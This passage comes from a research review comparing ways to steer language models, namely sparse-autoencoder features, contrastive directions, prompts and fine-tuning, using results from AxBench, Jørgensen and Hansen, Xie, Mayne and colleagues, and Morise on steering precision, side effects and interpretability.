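Labelled texts didn't help the researchers find that direction in the SAE's dictionary. They gave every method a detection score, the probability that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Contrastive directions scored 0.942 and SAE features 0.695. Choosing the feature that best separated the labelled texts raised the SAE score to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. This fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that detect something and features that produce it.

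*AxBench* is less informative about precision, because a higher overall score could come from more of the concept or from less damage to the rest of the answer. It also plots the concept grade against the instruction grade at different steering strengths, and ReFT-r1 had the highest concept grade at any given instruction grade. That makes it the most precise, in the sense used here, of the methods that steer along a direction, at least on this narrow measure of damage. *AxBench* didn't test knowledge, reasoning or safety under steering.

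### The 2026 reply

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that *AxBench* had underrated SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's labels. *AxBench* had already said that these labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen ran the *AxBench* steering test with their own labels, which came from Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball".

Features from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench* (roughly 0.6 for Gemma 2 9B). Prompts still scored higher. However, the two studies differ in many ways.

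| | *AxBench* | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Concepts | 500 machine-written labels per layer | Up to 50 feature–tag pairs from each of 11 forums |
| SAEs | Those with public labels | Sparser ones, with about 10 features active per token |
| Edit | Adding the feature's direction | Clamping the feature |
| Instructions per concept | 10, split once | 20, split repeatedly |
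| LoRA score | Measured on the study's own concepts | Copied from *AxBench* |

The last row is the biggest problem for the comparison with fine-tuning. Prompts also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too, so the SAE features matched LoRA's score only on easier concepts. The same caution applies to contrastive directions, whose scores Jørgensen and Hansen also took from *AxBench*. They could have made a direct comparison by building new directions from the same tagged posts.

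*AxBench* reports choosing the steering strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen's reply describes it as using one strength for all features. Tuning the strength for each feature therefore separates the two studies less than the reply suggests. The reply's main advantage was that it used 15 instructions to choose each strength, compared with five in *AxBench*.

Still, the improvement in SAE steering looks real. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to the original *AxBench* results, so the improvement didn't come simply from a more generous setup. The features they selected also outperformed random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. Better selection therefore explains part of the gain, as it did when Arad and colleagues filtered features by output score. But the researchers couldn't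 steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs, so the result may not extend far beyond Gemma.

The reply also contains some evidence about precision, and it favors prompts. The selected features scored nearly as well as prompting on the concept grade but lower overall, probably because the answers were less fluent and followed the instruction less closely. That would mean features did more damage to the answer for about the same amount of the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage".

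### Why these scores say little about safety

Neither study steered refusal, deception or any other safety behavior. A steered answer can also score well despite containing what a safety test would count as a side effect. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asked how to say "good evening" in French while the researchers steered with an alcohol feature. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. The same kind of intrusion was evidence of damage when O'Brien and colleagues' philosophy feature caused it in Phi-3 Mini.

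Prompts may also have less of an advantage on safety. Developers train models like Gemma to follow instructions, and nothing about an instruction to mention baseball would lead the models to refuse. A user who wants harmful help can argue against a safety prompt or try to get the model to ignore it, and *AxBench* lists such attacks as a weakness of prompting.

The safety results reported earlier are mixed. A system prompt damaged Phi-3 Mini far less than clamping a refusal feature did, but it also increased refusals much less. On political questions, prompts and features had comparable off-target effects. In realistic clinical tasks, a one-sentence instruction reduced racial bias more than removing features did.

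### Formatting and math

Xie compared single features with contrastive directions more directly in October 2025, using the same paired prompts to find both. The tasks were to follow formatting instructions that Xie had removed from the prompt, write in ten languages, and solve math problems. The table gives accuracy for some of them, including SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems.

| Task and model | Unsteered | Contrastive direction | Best single feature | Best simple prompt |
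|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON format, 9B | Not stated | 97.6% | 43.9% | 67.1% |
| Lowercase, 9B | 0% | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| Uppercase, 9B | 0% | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |
| GSM8K, 2B | 5.8% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 18.4% |
| GSM8K, 9B | 22.4% | 58.7% | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| SVAMP, 9B | 64.7% | 56.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Features and contrastive directions did about equally well at making the model answer in another language. Features failed at making it include a particular word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction. Xie concludes that features outperform contrastive directions on math and match them on formatting, but the JSON result is too lopsided to support the claim about formatting.

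The math results mostly reflect how the model began its answer. Constant steering with a strong feature made the model write "Since Since Since", so Xie reduced the strength rapidly over the first eight or nine tokens. The remaining steering was roughly equivalent to choosing an opening word. With the contrastive direction, Gemma 2 9B consistently started with "First", and adding "First" to the prompt gave nearly the same scores, 58.2% on GSM8K and 57.4% on SVAMP. The SAE feature's scores were close to those from adding "to". Giving the model eight worked examples beat every kind of steering, with 69.7% on GSM8K and 80.6% on SVAMP.

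Xie didn't measure side effects, but the contrastive direction that more than doubled accuracy on GSM8K also lowered it by almost nine points on SVAMP. The feature improved accuracy on both tests, but Xie reports its best result on each, and those results used different rates of decay.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) makes the clearest claim that features are more precise, based on work with an image model. Edits based on SAE features were more selective than a contrastive direction, which changed the target only slightly more than it changed other features. But the contrastive direction barely changed the target at all, so the comparison doesn't show how much that direction would change other features if it affected the target as strongly as the SAE edits did.

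### Reading a contrastive direction with an SAE

A contrastive direction is a sum of features plus a difference in reconstruction error, so researchers could try to combine the two methods by keeping the direction's relevant features and discarding the rest. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that running the direction through the SAE's encoder, the obvious way to find those features, gives misleading results.

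A contrastive direction for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, was built from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. When it was encoded with a sparse autoencoder, the two most active features had values of 95.0 and 36.3. Encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no information, produced the same top two features, at 89.1 and 35.9. Four of the top five features were also the same, so the apparent explanation of corrigibility was almost entirely an artifact.

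The encoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$ for each feature. Ordinary activations share a large component that is present whatever the text. For the top feature, that component makes $w_i \cdot x$ strongly negative, and the SAE learns a large positive $b_i$ to cancel it. Subtracting one mean activation from another to get a direction $v$ removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds all of $b_i$. Making $v$ longer doesn't help, because it scales $w_i \cdot v$ without restoring the shared component.

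The encoder also can't represent features that the direction reduces, because its ReLU sets negative values to zero. Among the features that fired on the prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the examples without corrigibility, so they should have negative values in the decomposition.

Worse, a negative value for one feature can show up as a positive value for another. One feature fired strongly on the negative examples, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with the direction of a second feature, which rarely fired on either set of examples. Moving an activation five units against the first direction therefore moves it about four units along the second. As a result, the SAE's output showed an increase in a feature that had almost nothing to do with the examples.

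Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding each example separately and then subtracting the feature values, but left testing this to future work. Each input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative, but the SAE makes a reconstruction error on both examples in a pair.

### Filtering a contrastive direction

Several methods work with such feature differences. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference in feature $i$'s average activation between examples that show the behavior and examples that don't. Morise describes two methods that use these differences in distinct ways:

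- SAE-CAA keeps only the largest positive and negative $\Delta_i$, multiplies each by its decoder direction, and adds up the results. This removes all the other features and the reconstruction error.
- SDCV, introduced by Zhao and colleagues in 2025, selects features whose $\Delta_i$ is large compared with their variance within each set. It multiplies their activations by a factor $m$ and then computes the contrastive direction as usual.

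Zhao and colleagues describe their method as denoising, but the formula shows that it doesn't remove anything. If $v$ is the original contrastive direction and $S$ is the set of selected features, the result before rescaling is

$$v + (m - 1)\sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

Suppose $v$ contains 3 units of refusal, 1 of rudeness and 1 of chemistry. Selecting refusal and setting $m = 5$ gives 15 units of refusal, while rudeness and chemistry stay at 1. Each unwanted part falls from a third of the size of the refusal part to a fifteenth. Any part of the behavior that the SAE failed to capture also stays in the vector, although its relative weight falls too.

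Neither calculation can show that chemistry is irrelevant. If all the harmful examples were about chemistry, the chemistry feature would differ consistently between the two sets and the program would select it. Someone would have to recognize from the feature's label, or from the texts on which it fires, that it is irrelevant.

SAE-TS, a method from Chalnev and colleagues, starts from the desired effect and uses the linear map described earlier to find a vector that should produce it. FGAA, which Soo and colleagues introduced in 2025, derives the target from contrasting examples and, like SAE-TS, uses a map from edits to their effects.

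### A comparison with a limit on damage

Morise's study, from November 2026, comes closer to a fair test because it compares methods only at settings that keep the text fluent and well formed. The model had to ask a question about a debate topic, such as compulsory voting. Morise steered it toward one of seven types of question without naming the type in the prompt. A language model classified each question and graded its fluency and form from 0 to 5. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B asked the intended type of question, using each steering method's best setting among those with an average grade of at least 4.9.

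| Type of question | Morise's method, layer 20 | Morise's method, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 20 | SDCV, layer 31 | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 79.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Causes | 95.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Scope | 64.0% | 92.5% | 75.5% | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 95.5% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Implementation | 99.5% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
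| Evidence | 76.0% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 96.5% | 94.0% | 79.5% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

Steering beat the prompt on five of the seven types, a much better result than SAE features had in *AxBench*. Much of the advantage comes from questions about scope, where Gemma may have interpreted the prompt differently from the judge. Without those questions, Morise's method averages 95% and SDCV 93%, both at layer 31, compared with 91% for the prompt.

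The comparison gives steering another advantage. Morise tried 17 strengths and two further settings for his own method, and reported the best result on the same 200 topics he used to compare methods. He reports no such search for the prompt, which might have done as well if he had reworded it for each type of question.

All the steering methods in this study use an SAE, so the study doesn't show whether features are more precise than a plain contrastive direction. It gives some evidence that choosing and weighting features better makes steering more effective at a given level of fluency. But a well-formed question can still be false or biased, and the grade wouldn't reflect that.

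Morise also steered a model toward harmless responses and tested it with jailbreak prompts, comparing his method with SDCV and SAE-CAA. A version of his method scored highest overall on eleven measures of safety. The differences were small, with harmlessness grades ranging only from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5 across all conditions, including no steering. All the methods used ten features and the same nominal strength, but the top-scoring version may have pushed harder toward safety in practice without being more precise.

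### Labelled data and interpretability

A single SAE feature seems to need the least data, but only if a suitable feature exists and someone can find it. Methods that combine features usually need labelled examples.

| Method | What a new behavior requires, apart from any SAE |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A written instruction |
| Fine-tuning in *AxBench* | 72 example responses |
| Contrastive direction | Examples with and without the behavior: 72 of each in *AxBench*, 340 pairs for Mayne and colleagues |
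| Single SAE feature | A label or a few prompts, then trial steering |
| Jørgensen and Hansen's selection | Text with human tags, including at least 50 posts with the relevant tag |
| SAE-TS | A target feature |
| FGAA, SAE-CAA and SDCV | Examples with and without the behavior |
| Morise's method | 10,000 to 16,000 generated texts for each type of question |

Not needing labels is therefore an advantage mainly for exploration. A developer who knows which behavior to control needs examples to check that steering works, and could also use those examples to build a contrastive direction. *AxBench* suggests that this costs very little for simple concepts, though good examples of subtle deception would be harder to get.

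Interpretability is a better reason to use an SAE, and a direction that combines several features is still partly interpretable. Morise examined the ten most influential features in his safety direction. Four had an obvious connection to safety, including some that fired on phrases such as "I cannot provide a". The other six fired on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". These findings don't explain why the direction makes responses safer, but they are a reason to test for side effects, since the steered model might become more formal or more inclined to lecture. A developer could also remove the six conversational features and see whether the safety benefit remains. Inspecting features this way is much harder with the 100 that Morise used for Gemma.

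A developer can get much of this benefit while steering with a plain contrastive direction. The developer can encode the examples separately with the SAE to list the features in which they differ, then steer with the original direction. However, the list may omit whatever makes the direction work, because part of the direction is in the SAE's reconstruction error. Mayne and colleagues suggest checking this by rebuilding the direction from its features and testing whether it steers the model as the original did. In earlier work they cite, directions that were encoded directly and then rebuilt often failed this test.
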